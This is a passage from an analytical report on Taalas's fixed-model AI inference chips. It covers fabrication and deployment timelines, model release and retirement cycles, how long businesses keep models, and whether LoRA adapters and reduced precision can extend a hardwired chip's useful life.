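A mask shop then writes each of the two patterns with an electron beam, inspects the masks and repairs any flaws. This probably takes one or two weeks.

The time needed to finish the wafers depends on where the two custom layers sit in the stack, because the factory must add those two before any layers above them. At the usual pace, ten remaining layers take 10 to 15 days, and forty take six to nine weeks. Cherney writes that Taalas customises a "nearly complete" chip, which suggests that few layers remain. Factories will move urgent wafers to the front of the queue for a fee.

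After that, technicians test the chips on the wafer, cut up the wafer, mount the working chips in packages and test them again. Packaging should take only one to three weeks, because the chips have no HBM to connect. Final testing and fitting the chips to cards might take another two to four weeks. Testing should be fairly simple, because engineers can give the same prompts to the chip and to a GPU running the rounded model, then compare the results.

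Installing the cards in servers and connecting them to the customer's software might take two to four weeks. The cards' low power use helps because, as The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* points out, a ten-card server can go into an ordinary air-cooled data centre.

The time needed for customer approval varies most. A start-up might switch its traffic over in a few days, while a bank might spend months reviewing any change to a system that deals with its customers. The bank could do much of that review on GPUs while TSMC makes the chips, but it couldn't test the chips' reliability and security until they arrived.

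### Which stages the two months covers

Published accounts disagree about what the claimed two months covers. Bajic counts from when Taalas receives a model until it is "realized in hardware", which could mean anything from a bare chip to a working server. The Next Platform gives the most ambitious version, in which customers go from weights to cards running inference in that time. Cherney says TSMC takes two months to finish fabricating the customised chip, so conversion, packaging and installation could all take extra time. SiliconANGLE calls the two months Taalas's "tape-out time". Read literally, that would mean two months of design work before fabrication starts.

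SiliconANGLE's wording is probably loose, since an automated flow shouldn't need two months to produce two wiring patterns. The difference between Cherney and The Next Platform is harder to dismiss. At a day to a day and a half per layer, two months is enough for 40 to 60 layers, which is a lot to add to a nearly complete chip. Cherney's two months may include making the masks and some of the packaging and testing, which would bring Cherney's account close to The Next Platform's. Or the custom layers may be lower in the stack than "nearly complete" implies, in which case two months from weights to cards looks too optimistic.

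None of the versions includes time for the customer's approval or for installation in the customer's servers, so a buyer should expect to wait at least a few weeks longer than two months, even if Taalas meets its target.

The best evidence would be a second model. If a developer released one in March and the public could use it on a Taalas chip in May, that would leave little to dispute. Llama 3.1 8B can't provide that evidence because, although Taalas showed the chip about 19 months after Meta released the model, it spent much of that time designing the HC1 itself. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, guessed that Taalas must have "quite a long lead time" for new models because its 4-bit format was still to come. That is better evidence of how long a new base takes than of how long a new model takes on an existing base.

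In February, Bajic said that a second model for the HC1, a mid-sized reasoning model, would reach Taalas's laboratory in the spring and join its online service shortly afterwards. There seems to be no public report that it did. In August, ServeTheHome was still describing the HC1 as a demonstrator running Llama 3.1 8B, and said that how long it would take to become a shipping product was one of the biggest open questions about the deal. Taalas may have finished the second model without announcing it while negotiating with AMD, so the lack of a report doesn't show that the method failed, but it does leave the two-month claim without a public demonstration.

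Futurum writes that Taalas has proved its process "ships silicon in two months", but its later statement that the figure comes from the company and needs validation in production is closer to the evidence.

### Nine months or sixteen for OpenAI's chip

Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom, shows how long a fully custom chip takes when the work goes unusually fast. OpenAI (2026) said when it unveiled the chip in June that it had gone "from design to production in nine months", with help from its own models. Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* quotes more precise wording from the same announcement, "from initial design to manufacturing tape-out", so "production" here means sending the design to the factory, not making chips in volume.

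*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out, which is also where OpenAI's nine months end. That puts tape-out in about autumn 2025 and the start of the nine months around the beginning of that year. OpenAI presumably spent the first seven months building the team and deciding what to make.

Neither count includes the time after tape-out. In June 2026 the chip was still in validation and early testing, according to Techtime. In late August, Shan and colleagues expected OpenAI to have only engineering samples for some time. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to deploy the first chips by the end of the year. On that schedule, Jalapeño will have taken about two and a half years from the first hires to deployment, more than three times the nine months in the announcement.

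Taalas's two months would be a small fraction of that, but OpenAI designed a whole chip, and on a newer process than the HC1's. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* says TSMC makes OpenAI's chip at 3 nanometres. The equivalent job at Taalas was designing the HC1, which took about two and a half years from the company's founding to the public demonstration.

Jalapeño is also programmable. Shan and colleagues saw it run DeepSeek R1, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS, three open-weight models from different developers. When OpenAI has a new model, its engineers can load the weights onto chips they already own, though they may have to tune some software. Loading the weights is much faster than waiting two months for a new chip, even though two months is very fast for new silicon.

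### Fifty chips for one model

All of this assumes a model that fits on one chip. A trillion-weight model would need 50 HC2 chips. TSMC could start all of them from the same stored wafers, but each chip would need its own pair of masks, so the model would need 100 masks.

The masks alone would add some time. If a mask shop could finish ten pairs a week, the last pair would be ready after five weeks instead of one. The factory could start on the earlier designs in the meantime, so the whole set would arrive about four weeks later than a single chip.

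A mistake would cause a longer delay than that, because one faulty design would hold up the other 49. Suppose each design has a 99% chance of coming back on time and without faults. If the designs succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 50 succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 99.9% each, it rises to 95%. Taalas may be able to get close to the higher figure, because the designs share nearly all their layers and software can check the other two layers against the weights. But a bug in that software could spoil all 50.

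Defects waste about the same proportion of chips for a 50-chip model as for a one-chip model, because the factory tests each chip and throws the bad ones away before assembling a set. Getting equal numbers of each design is harder. If 44% of chips work and the factory makes one wafer per design, each wafer will have 28 good chips on average, but the unluckiest will have only about 19. The customer would then get 19 complete sets, and the extra chips from the other wafers would be useful only as spares. With 25 wafers per design, the unluckiest design would fall only about 6% short of the average, so this mainly affects small orders.

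Spare parts are a longer-lasting burden. Suppose an operator runs 20 copies of the model on 1,000 chips, and 2% of the chips fail each year. If the chips were identical GPUs, 28 spares would have about a 96% chance of lasting the year. If each copy instead needed 50 different fixed chips, the operator would need three spares of each kind, 150 in all, for the same chance. It could keep fewer spares by shutting down one copy and using its chips as parts. It could also order more from TSMC, but would have to wait for the factory to finish another batch, perhaps to get just one design.

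Taalas hasn't publicly run a model this way. The Next Platform published the company's comparison of its hardware with Nvidia's B200 on DeepSeek R1 and guessed that Taalas had used about 35 cards. The Kaitchup describes the result, about 12,000 tokens per second per user, as a simulation.

As of February, Bajic planned to deploy a frontier model on HC2 in the winter. Cherney reported that a processor for a model such as GPT-5.2 was due by the end of 2026. The Next Platform expected a Llama 3.1 model with 20 billion weights on a single chip by the summer. That may be a misunderstanding, because Meta never released Llama 3.1 in that size. There seems to be no public report of a working HC2 so far. Bajic's winter deadline hasn't passed, but he set it before the acquisition, and AMD may have changed the plan.

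### A timeline for one model

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model with 20 billion weights on 4 January 2027. Suppose also that HC2 works, that the model fits on one chip and that TSMC has enough part-built wafers in storage.

In the fast case, the buyer has already decided to use the model, and Taalas has tested cards ready eight weeks after receiving the weights, as in The Next Platform's version of the claim. In the slow case, the buyer first spends six weeks judging whether the model is worth putting on a chip. The masks and wafers then take nine weeks, in line with Cherney's version, and every other stage takes longer too.

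| Stage completed | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases the model | 4 January 2027 | 4 January 2027 |
| Taalas receives the weights and the order | 4 January | 15 February |
| Conversion and checks | 11 January | 15 March |
| Two masks | 18 January | 29 March |
| Finished wafers | 8 February | 17 May |
| Packaging | 15 February | 7 June |
| Testing and fitting to cards | 1 March | 5 July |
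| Installation in servers | 15 March | 2 August |
| Customer approval and start of service | 29 March | 27 September |

The chips enter service 12 weeks after the model's release in the fast case and 38 weeks after in the slow case. More than half of the 26-week difference comes from the buyer's decision, installation and approval, which Taalas and TSMC can do little to speed up. If testing revealed a fault in the custom layers, Taalas would have to repeat every step from the masks onwards, which would delay the start of service to 17 May in the fast case and January 2028 in the slow case.

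A company that builds its own model could start earlier, because it has the weights before anyone else. If it sent Taalas the final weights eight weeks before release, on 9 November 2026, then on the fast schedule tested cards would be ready on release day and the chips would be in service by 1 February. But developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before they release it. If the weights changed after the mask shop had started work, the company would have to either launch an older version on the chips or pay for new masks.

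## How quickly models are replaced and how long businesses keep them

A fixed-model chip enters service 12 to 38 weeks after its model's release, when part of the model's life has already passed. The time left depends less on how often new models come out than on how long customers keep wanting the old one.

### How often new models appear

The best dates for closed models come from the developers' retirement schedules. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the earliest retirement date for each new Claude model is a year after its launch, and older models have a date in their names. The dates in the names can be a few weeks early, but this barely affects the medians. OpenAI also puts dates in many of its model names. Most of the dates for Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open-weight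 models. The date for Qwen 3.8 comes from Willison.

| Family | Versions since the start of 2025 | Gap between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4 (May 2025), 4.1 (Aug), 4.5 (Nov), 4.6 (Feb 2026), 4.7 (Apr), 4.8 (May), 5 (Jul), 5.5 (Sep) | median 70 days |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.7 (Feb 2025), 4 (May), 4.5 (Sep), 4.6 (Feb 2026), 5 (Jun), 5.5 (Sep) | median about 130 days |
| Claude Haiku | 4.5 (Oct 2025), 5.5 (Oct 2026) | 357 days |
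| Claude Fable | 5 (Jun 2026), 5.1 (Sep), 5.2 (Nov) | median 77 days |
| OpenAI GPT | 5 (Aug 2025), 5.1 (Nov), then 5.2 to 5.6, 6 and 6.1 by Nov 2026 | average of two months or less |
| Qwen | 3 (Apr 2025), an update (Jul), 3.5 (Feb 2026), 3.8 (by Aug) | median six months or less |

Across the four Claude lines, the median gap between versions is 84 days, or 12 weeks. A Taalas chip takes the same time to enter service on the fast schedule, so if each new version made the last one useless, the chip would be obsolete at about the time it entered service.

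Most of these releases are updates within a generation. If a new generation means a change in the whole version number, Anthropic took 14 months to go from Opus 4 to Opus 5, OpenAI took at most 16 months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6, and Meta took 12 months to go from Llama 3 to Llama 4. Meta has released little in the Llama family since. Developers choose version numbers partly for marketing, so the distinction between an update and a new generation is imprecise. A fixed-model chip can't run either kind of release, but a customer whose software already works has less reason to want a small update than a new generation.

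Smaller models may also be replaced less often. Anthropic released eight versions of Opus in the period but only two of Haiku, its small, cheap model. OpenAI released GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano seven months apart. Businesses often use small models for simple, high-volume work, which is also the work that best suits fixed-model chips, so frontier models are probably replaced faster than the models a chip's owner would use.

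Some published figures make the market sound even faster. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) counts 15 notable releases in 29 days, but they range from a speech model with 556 million weights to a general one with 952 billion, and hardly any customer would choose between those two. Tunguz writes in *The AI Colander* (2026) that the average frontier model keeps its lead for 41 days. He is a venture capitalist, and investors like him benefit when startups can switch models easily. Even if the figure is right, it only measures how soon a better model appears.

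### When developers switch models off

Customers have to stop using a closed model when its developer retires it, so the published retirement dates set an upper limit on how long they can keep it, at least on the developer's own service.

| Model | Released | Retired or due to retire | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | January 2027 | 30 |
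| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | April 2027 | 12 |

Six Claude models released in 2025 have retirement dates so far, each 12 to about 14 months after release. For Claude models released in 2024, the gap was 12 to 25 months. OpenAI has generally kept its models available longer, though it is also retiring its recent ones sooner than it used to.

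Part of this apparent decline arises because a model released in 2025 can only have a retirement date by now if its developer chose one fairly quickly, so the long-lived models are still missing from the data. Haiku 4.5 was almost 14 months old in early December 2026 and had no retirement date. Since Anthropic gives 60 days' notice, it will last at least 15 months. Small models have lasted the longest of those in the table, but GPT-5.4 nano is a reason not to rely on that.

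If a closed model lasts 13 months, its chip would be in service for about ten months on the fast schedule and only four on the slow one. A developer that ordered the chips before the model's release might get twelve months of service.

However, retirement dates may understate how long a model would last on fixed-model chips. Anthropic retires models to make room for new ones, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also mentions the cost and complexity of keeping old models available. This makes sense on GPUs, because the hardware that runs an old model could run its successor instead. A fixed-model chip has no other use, and switching off its model would free only some electricity and a slot in a rack. A developer that had already paid for the chips would therefore have good reason to keep selling the old model, perhaps at a discount. The developer would still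 have to maintain the service around the model, and both companies say they also want to move customers to safer models.

The dates also vary between sellers, which suggests that they depend on business decisions as much as on the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but will keep it available to developers until January 2027. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and offers each one for at least 12 months, with six more for existing customers. According to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a summary of Microsoft's schedule by the monitoring service Intertwinesys, Azure's standard GPT-4o service was to end on 31 March 2026. GPT-4.1 was to leave Azure in October 2026, three months before OpenAI's own shutdown of the model.

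### What people go on using

Demand can collapse well before a developer retires a model. GPT-4o was about 20 months old and accounted for 0.1% of daily traffic when OpenAI announced that the model would leave ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (ypyl, 2026), a summary on a personal website. But OpenAI had moved its customers to GPT-5 the previous summer, so the figure mostly measures how many people deliberately switched back. In a service as large as ChatGPT, 0.1% of traffic may still keep some chips busy, but an owner that had bought enough chips for the model's busiest month would have nearly all of them idle.

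Some customers who choose their own models also switch quickly. OpenRouter is a service that routes requests to hundreds of models from different companies. Citing its data, Tunguz reports that even the most loyal groups of new users shrink to about 40% of their original size after five months, while for other models the figure is below 10%. Ordinary business software keeps roughly 90% of its users over the same period. The OpenRouter percentages are shares of users, not of the work they send, and the service attracts people who like to compare models, since switching there usually means changing one line of code. A bank with its own servers would probably switch much less often.

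Lambert and Brand used OpenRouter's monthly lists of the ten busiest open-weight models. Meta's models handled 37.4% of the tokens on the January 2025 list, but by August no Meta model made the top ten. That is a steep fall in seven months, even if people still used Meta's models outside the top ten.

Download counts, however, suggest that older models remain popular. Lambert and Brand recorded the counts on 23 May 2026 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Among models with seven to nine billion weights, the newest of the ten most downloaded was Qwen3-8B, which was 13 months old. Llama 2 7B, from 2023, was still on the list.

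These are lifetime totals, so older models have had longer to collect downloads. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from Lambert's own newsletter, Interconnects, avoids this problem by looking at recent months. At the start of 2026, Llama models were still by far the most downloaded from any Western developer, although Meta had stopped updating them. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, describes a similar pattern in a later Hugging Face report. Over a seven-month period, no model published in 2026 was among that year's 25 most downloaded, and downloads tended to go to older, stable models that companies had already built into their systems.

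One of those older models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had about 1.55 billion downloads in the seven months. It turns text into lists of numbers so that software can search documents by meaning. Lists from two models aren't comparable, so a company that switches has to process its whole archive again, which is one reason a business might keep an old model for years. But all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is a poor candidate for a Taalas chip because it is small enough to run on an ordinary processor.

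Downloads also don't measure how much a model is used, because Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files. An automated test that fetches a model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that copies it once and serves millions of customers adds one. Lambert and Brand think the counts are still useful because they broadly agree with other measures of adoption, but Llama is an exception.

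The most likely explanation is that businesses keep the same model in existing systems but choose different ones for new projects. In August 2024, 44% of new adapted models on Hugging Face were based on one of Meta's models. By February 2026, Meta's share was 11% and Qwen's was 69%. If this explanation is right, a chip's owner could count on existing customers for some time but would struggle to replace those who left.

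There is a longer record of scientists' use of models. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cited them, using an AI classifier to separate papers that used a model for their research from those that only mentioned it. Trišović then fitted a curve to the yearly number of papers using each model and defined the model's lifespan as the time its use stayed above half the peak. Lifespans were 23% shorter for each later year of release. Models from 2019 took four years on average to reach their peak, and those from 2023 took a year and a half.

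This result is least reliable for the newest models. A model from 2023 had only three yearly counts by the end of 2025, and the kind of curve Trišović used can pass through any three points exactly. The model also counted only if its peak fell within those three years. When Trišović checked for this by restricting the sample to models with a longer record, the trend weakened only slightly, so the shortening is probably real even if the exact rate is wrong. Papers also appear months after the work they describe, so actual use would peak earlier than citations do. A researcher starting a new project each year has less to lose by switching than a business with a working product.

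This evidence suggests that a popular model will probably stay useful for longer than a few weeks or months, but none of it directly measures how long businesses run a model on their own hardware, which is what a chip buyer most needs to know. Assuming a life of five years, as a company might for ordinary servers, would be much riskier.

### Llama 3.1 8B after two years

Llama 3.1 8B was about 19 months old when Taalas showed it running on the HC1 in February 2026. heise online called this "quite old in the AI arms race", and Bajic agreed that it was "clearly not on the leading edge". Taalas had picked the model because it was small and freely available, which made the first chip easier to produce. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in the same month as the HC1 demonstration.

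The model was never strong on difficult work. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* reports that in the original tests, the version trained to follow instructions solved 84.5% of a set of school maths problems but only 30.4% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions where guessing would get 25%.

By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B* listed the model as outdated and gave it 7 points on the firm's intelligence index. The median was 6 for its comparison group, open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion weights that answer without reasoning first. That group excludes the models that have improved most. Qwen 3.8 27B, which is in the same size range, scored 52 in August, according to Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026). The two scores may come from different versions of the index, so the exact gap means little,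 and Qwen has more than three times as many weights. Still, a customer would have little reason to choose Llama for anything that needs careful reasoning.

People still use Llama 3.1 8B. Its instruction-tuned version had 152.4 million downloads by May 2026, more than any other model of its size that Lambert and Brand tracked. In October, six companies were still selling access to Llama 3.1 8B, according to Artificial Analysis. Sorting messages or extracting names and dates from documents doesn't require a frontier model, and a business whose prompt works well may see no reason to change it.

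If Taalas had been ready when Meta released the model in July 2024, and its chips had entered service 12 weeks later, they would have had about ten months before Llama dropped out of the busiest models on OpenRouter. Judging by downloads and the companies still selling the model, the chips could still be in use today, after more than two years. A buyer's return would have depended heavily on which kind of customer it served.

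This is also a favorable example, because few models become as popular as Llama 3.1 8B. The gpt-oss models that ServeTheHome cited are favorable examples for the same reason. By Lambert and Brand's count, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, about six times as many as the runner-up in its size class.

Waiting to see which models stay popular lowers a chip buyer's risk of choosing badly, but it also shortens the chip's useful life. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model in its class at the same age. gpt-oss-120b had 19 times that benchmark after a week and 20 times after six months. MiniMax M2.1, from a Chinese developer, also started well, at four times the benchmark, but was below it by day 90. A buyer who waited three months would have seen MiniMax M2.1 fall behind, but would have had three months' less use from a chip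 built for gpt-oss-120b.

### Who can keep a model unchanged

A business that uses an open-weight model can decide for itself when to replace it. The Llama 3.1 licence, for example, lets people copy, change and distribute the model without paying Meta. The licence has no expiry date, and Meta can end it only if the user breaks the terms or sues over intellectual property in the model. A company can therefore keep using the weights it downloaded in 2024 after Meta releases newer models.

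Meta's licence for Llama covers products that contain the model, though it doesn't mention chips. A chipmaker would presumably have to include a copy of the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need separate permission. This requirement probably applies to some of the largest cloud operators, whose many customers could keep the chips in use.

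People who are allowed to keep a model may not want to. Trišović found that open weights made little difference to how long scientists used a model, after accounting for its year of release.

Only the developer of a closed model can supply its weights, so a business that depends on GPT-5 can't have a GPT-5 chip made unless OpenAI agrees. OpenAI would have to trust Taalas and TSMC with weights it normally keeps secret. Customising the model doesn't give the customer more control, because OpenAI shuts down customised versions along with the original. But OpenAI sometimes lets customers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which suggests that a few value an old model enough to cover its running costs.

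Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models and hopes to offer the models to the public again one day. Fixed-model chips are unlikely to be a cheap way to do so, because a retired model has usually lost most of its traffic. For a large model, Anthropic would have to pay for dozens of chip designs to serve very few people.

### Why some buyers don't want a better model

For some customers, a new model mainly means extra work. Their prompts and safety checks fit the old model's behavior, and a replacement that is better on average can still fail at a task the old one handled well. In February 2026, Patel (2026), a customer on a Microsoft support forum, was anxious to replace a GPT-4o model "before my prod goes down", meaning the live system. In a November thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user asked the company not to retire two of its speech models because "familiar voices matter".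 These are individual complaints, so they aren't evidence of how common the problem is.

Regulated businesses have a stronger reason to avoid change, because they may have to prove that a system works before using it and again after altering it. If a bank takes four months to approve a model and starts on release day, it gets nine months of use from a model that lasts 13 months. The bank also can't approve a successor within Anthropic's 60-day notice period, so it has to start before the notice arrives. OpenAI's policy of giving six months' notice for its main models would allow enough time, but customers of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o got only three months.

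Researchers have a similar problem, since they can't repeat an experiment on a model that no longer exists. Trišović points out that the developer of a closed model can also change its behaviour without telling anyone, and cites earlier work that found such changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 within three months. Archived open weights avoid both problems.

Keeping a model unchanged also has drawbacks. Llama 3.1 8B's training data ends in December 2023, so a business has to put anything more recent in the prompt. If someone finds a reliable way to make the model give dangerous or embarrassing answers, the owner can't fix the weights and will have to work around the weakness with filters or an adapter.

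A customer who wants stability can also get it from a GPU, which will run the same downloaded weights for years and lets its owner change models whenever the business is ready. The Taalas chip may even add an approval step, because Taalas rounds the weights and the bank would have to test the rounded version too. Being unable to change the model is a smaller drawback for such a customer than the analysts assumed, but the chip still has to be faster or cheaper than a GPU to be worth buying.

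## What can be changed on a finished chip

The owner of a Taalas chip can still change the prompt, the size of the model's context window and a small set of extra weights. If those changes could keep an old model competitive with new ones, the chip would stay useful longer than developers' release schedules suggest.

### What stays open

Bajic names two features of the HC1 that can be changed, its adapters and the size of its context window. The context window is the most text the model can take into account at once, including both prompt and answer. Taalas does not give the HC1's maximum. Llama 3.1 8B can handle about 128,000 tokens, but its KV cache would then fill about 17 gigabytes, and the HC1's SRAM can hold the cache for fewer than 7,000 tokens. Even with smaller cache entries, the chip could handle only a small fraction of the context that the model can handle on a GPU.

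A company can rewrite the instructions in its prompt whenever it likes, and a search program can find relevant documents and add them. But a ten-page contract might use up nearly all of the HC1's context window.

The base weights are permanent, and so is the architecture (the number of layers, the sizes of the matrices and the way attention works). The vocabulary is almost certainly permanent too, because each of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens has its own rows of weights in the model, about a billion weights in total. If the vocabulary breaks the words of some language into many small pieces, the chip will always need more tokens for that language.

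Other designs leave different parts changeable. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a 16-chip system for gpt-oss-120b that keeps the token lookup table in HBM, where an operator could presumably edit it. The paper leaves programmable rules for choosing the next token to future work, along with adapters, which a fixed-model chip can use only if its designers planned for them.

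### How an adapter works

Each layer of a model multiplies lists of numbers by matrices of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can change every weight in a matrix W. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, usually scaled by a constant:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. In an adapter of rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the number in W. Their product has the same dimensions as W, so the adapter can adjust all 16.8 million weights, but it can't adjust each one independently.

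On a GPU, an operator can work out W' in advance and load it in place of W, so the adapter adds no work later. This is impossible when W is part of the wiring. *TOM* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a read-only chip can get the same result. The simulated design multiplies the input by W and, separately, by A and B, then adds the two results. The adapter sits in SRAM, where it competes with the KV cache for space.

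Apple's Neural Engine, an AI processor in the company's devices, has a milder version of the same problem, because its software fixes a model's weights when it compiles the program. *Orion* (2026) supplies the adapter as an input instead, so a user can swap adapters without recompiling.

The extra arithmetic is small. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on another read-only design, puts it at 0.7% of the operations in the adapted layers. Memory is the tighter limit. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives the size of a Llama 3.1 8B adapter at ranks 1 and 256, and sizes in between are proportional to rank. The last column assumes one byte for each adapter number and two for each cache value.

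| Rank | Extra numbers | Compared with the model's 8 billion weights | Space taken from the KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million | 0.03% | about 20 tokens |
| 16 | 44 million | 0.5% | about 340 tokens |
| 64 | 176 million | 2% | about 1,300 tokens |
| 256 | 700 million | 9% | about 5,400 tokens |

The Kaitchup writes enthusiastically about adding large adapters to the frozen Llama, but a rank-256 adapter would leave the HC1 with room for fewer than 2,000 tokens of conversation.

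Sharing a chip also takes memory. Twenty customers with a rank-16 adapter each would need 880 megabytes, nearly all the SRAM the HC1 could have. The server could instead keep the adapters in its ordinary memory and copy each one to the chip when a request arrives. At 25 gigabytes per second, each copy takes about two milliseconds, enough time for the chip to generate 30 tokens.

### ROMA

*ROMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement in more detail than Taalas has published. The proposed chip would have 1.86 gigabytes of read-only memory for the base model and 288 megabytes of SRAM for the adapter and KV cache. It would hold either a Llama model with three billion weights at 4 bits each or one with eight billion at 2 bits. Its estimated area is 504 square millimetres on a 7-nanometre process, and its estimated power draw is 33 watts. These figures come from chip-design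 software, since nobody has built the chip.

With a rank-16 adapter and an empty cache, ROMA would generate 24,100 tokens per second on the larger model and 31,800 on the smaller one. With 4,000 tokens in the cache, it would still exceed 10,000 on both. Raising the rank from 16 to 64 lengthened prefill by less than 5% and had little effect on decode. Taalas hasn't published the HC1's speed with an adapter loaded, but ROMA suggests the slowdown needn't be large.

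The adapter's rank matters much more when memory is short. In a version of ROMA with only 64 megabytes of SRAM, the smaller model has room for 736 tokens with a rank-16 adapter and none with a rank-64 adapter.

Wang and colleagues justify fixing the base model by arguing that base models have largely converged, because their training already uses nearly all the available data. They expect the model to be updated on a timescale of years. A year later, Guan and colleagues, who include several of the same people, gave yearly replacement as an example, which is closer to the 12 to 16 months that recent model generations have lasted. Both designs are for phones, robots and similar devices, which people replace every few years anyway.

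### What adapters can teach a model

Thinking Machines trained adapters of many ranks on Llama and Qwen models and compared them with full fine-tuning. The adapters did just as well on small and medium-sized sets of examples. Learning slowed on sets too large for the adapter's capacity, and it slowed sooner at lower ranks.

Baseten (2025), which sells AI infrastructure, found much the same on a practical task, writing clinical notes. Adapters of rank 8 and above performed about as well as full fine-tuning even at 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 did worse. *LoRA Without Regret* reports favourable results partly because its experiments used carefully chosen settings. *LoFT* (2025), which proposes an improved method, says ordinary LoRA can still be less accurate than full fine-tuning and often learns more slowly.

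An adapter's effect also depends on which parts of the model it is applied to. Thinking Machines found that adapting only the attention matrices worked clearly worse than adapting the larger matrices that follow them, even with the same number of extra weights. Zhang and colleagues found an even larger difference when they adapted a seven-billion-weight model to SQuAD, a reading test. Adapters on four of the seven kinds of matrix barely improved the model's score, while adapters on the other three, with fewer extra weights, raised the share of exactly correct answers from 3.8% to 12.1%.

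A GPU user can apply an adapter to different matrices if the first choice works badly, but a chip designer has to decide in advance where the circuits will let an adapter add its result. Taalas hasn't said which matrices the HC1's adapters can be applied to.

This evidence is encouraging for a business with a narrow task. A few thousand examples of good replies could teach a fixed Llama model the company's tone, its document formats or the categories it uses to sort complaints. The business could update the adapter every week without changing the chip.

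### Whether an adapter can replace a new generation

Matching a newer model is much harder. Research cited by Thinking Machines found that a network can store about two bits per weight. By that estimate, a rank-256 adapter holds 1.4 billion bits and Llama 3.1 8B holds about 16 billion. A developer training a new model of the same size can change all 16 billion bits, while the chip's owner can only add about 9% as many. This is a rough guide, because the two-bit figure comes from artificial data and very long training. A more realistic rank-16 adapter would add only about 0.5%.

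On SQuAD, the adapted model tripled its score but still gave an exactly correct answer to only one question in eight. Adapters on all seven kinds of matrix brought that to 13.6%. Exact matching counts a correct answer in different words as wrong, but even on a measure that gives partial credit, the score rose only from 32.5 to 40.8.

Reasoning may be an exception. Developers often teach it through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts at many problems. Thinking Machines argues that each attempt supplies only about one bit of information, because the model learns little more than whether it succeeded. In the company's tests on maths problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

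DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, on about 5.3 million attempts at problems. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result, though it hasn't tested this at that scale. If the prediction is right, the owner of a chip made in 2024 could have added one of the main advances of 2025 to it.

This would be awkward to do on the HC1. Reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, and every token takes up space in the KV cache. In one experiment, Thinking Machines limited the notes to 8,192 tokens and acknowledged that this held the model back. At two bytes per value, even that many tokens would overflow the HC1's cache. The chip could fill the cache in less than half a second, so memory would limit the length of the notes long before waiting time did.

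Reinforcement learning also builds on what the model learned in its original training. Thinking Machines ran some of its maths tests on Llama because Qwen's original training had included data that improves maths performance. An adapter trained on rewards alone can't supply what a model learns from such data. No adapter can give the chip more layers, a form of attention that needs less computation, or the ability to take in images if the base model lacks the parts for it.

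So an adapter can probably extend a chip's life when a customer's task hardly changes, but a customer who wants the abilities of next-generation models will usually need a new chip. The most direct test would be to try to bring Llama 3.1 8B up to the level of a 2026 model with an adapter alone, but no one seems to have published such an attempt.

### Reduced precision

An owner also can't change the precision that Taalas chose for the weights. Developers usually release weights at 16 bits, which allows 65,536 different values, while three bits allow eight and six bits allow 64. Designers reduce the loss by giving each small group of weights its own scale, as ROMA does for every 128 weights, but rounding to eight values still loses information.

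Bajic hasn't said how much quality the HC1 loses from its mix of 3-bit and 6-bit weights. No one outside Taalas seems to have published tests of the loss, although The Next Platform reported in February that developers could apply for access and run their own.

Such a test would be easy to run. A tester would give the HC1 and a GPU running the original weights the school maths test that Meta used. It has 1,319 questions, enough to detect a drop in accuracy of about three percentage points. At 200 tokens per answer, the HC1 would write all its answers in less than half a minute.

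Nexithon Technologies identifies HC2's 4-bit format as MXFP4, which gives every 32 weights a shared scale. Some models may then need little further rounding. Liu and colleagues point out that gpt-oss comes with 4-bit weights, although OpenAI kept a small part of the model at higher precision. Guan and colleagues use a model whose developers trained it from the start with only three possible values per weight, and report that it matches 16-bit models of its size on standard tests. The loss of quality on the HC1 therefore seems to come mainly from rounding a model that Meta hadn't designed to be rounded.

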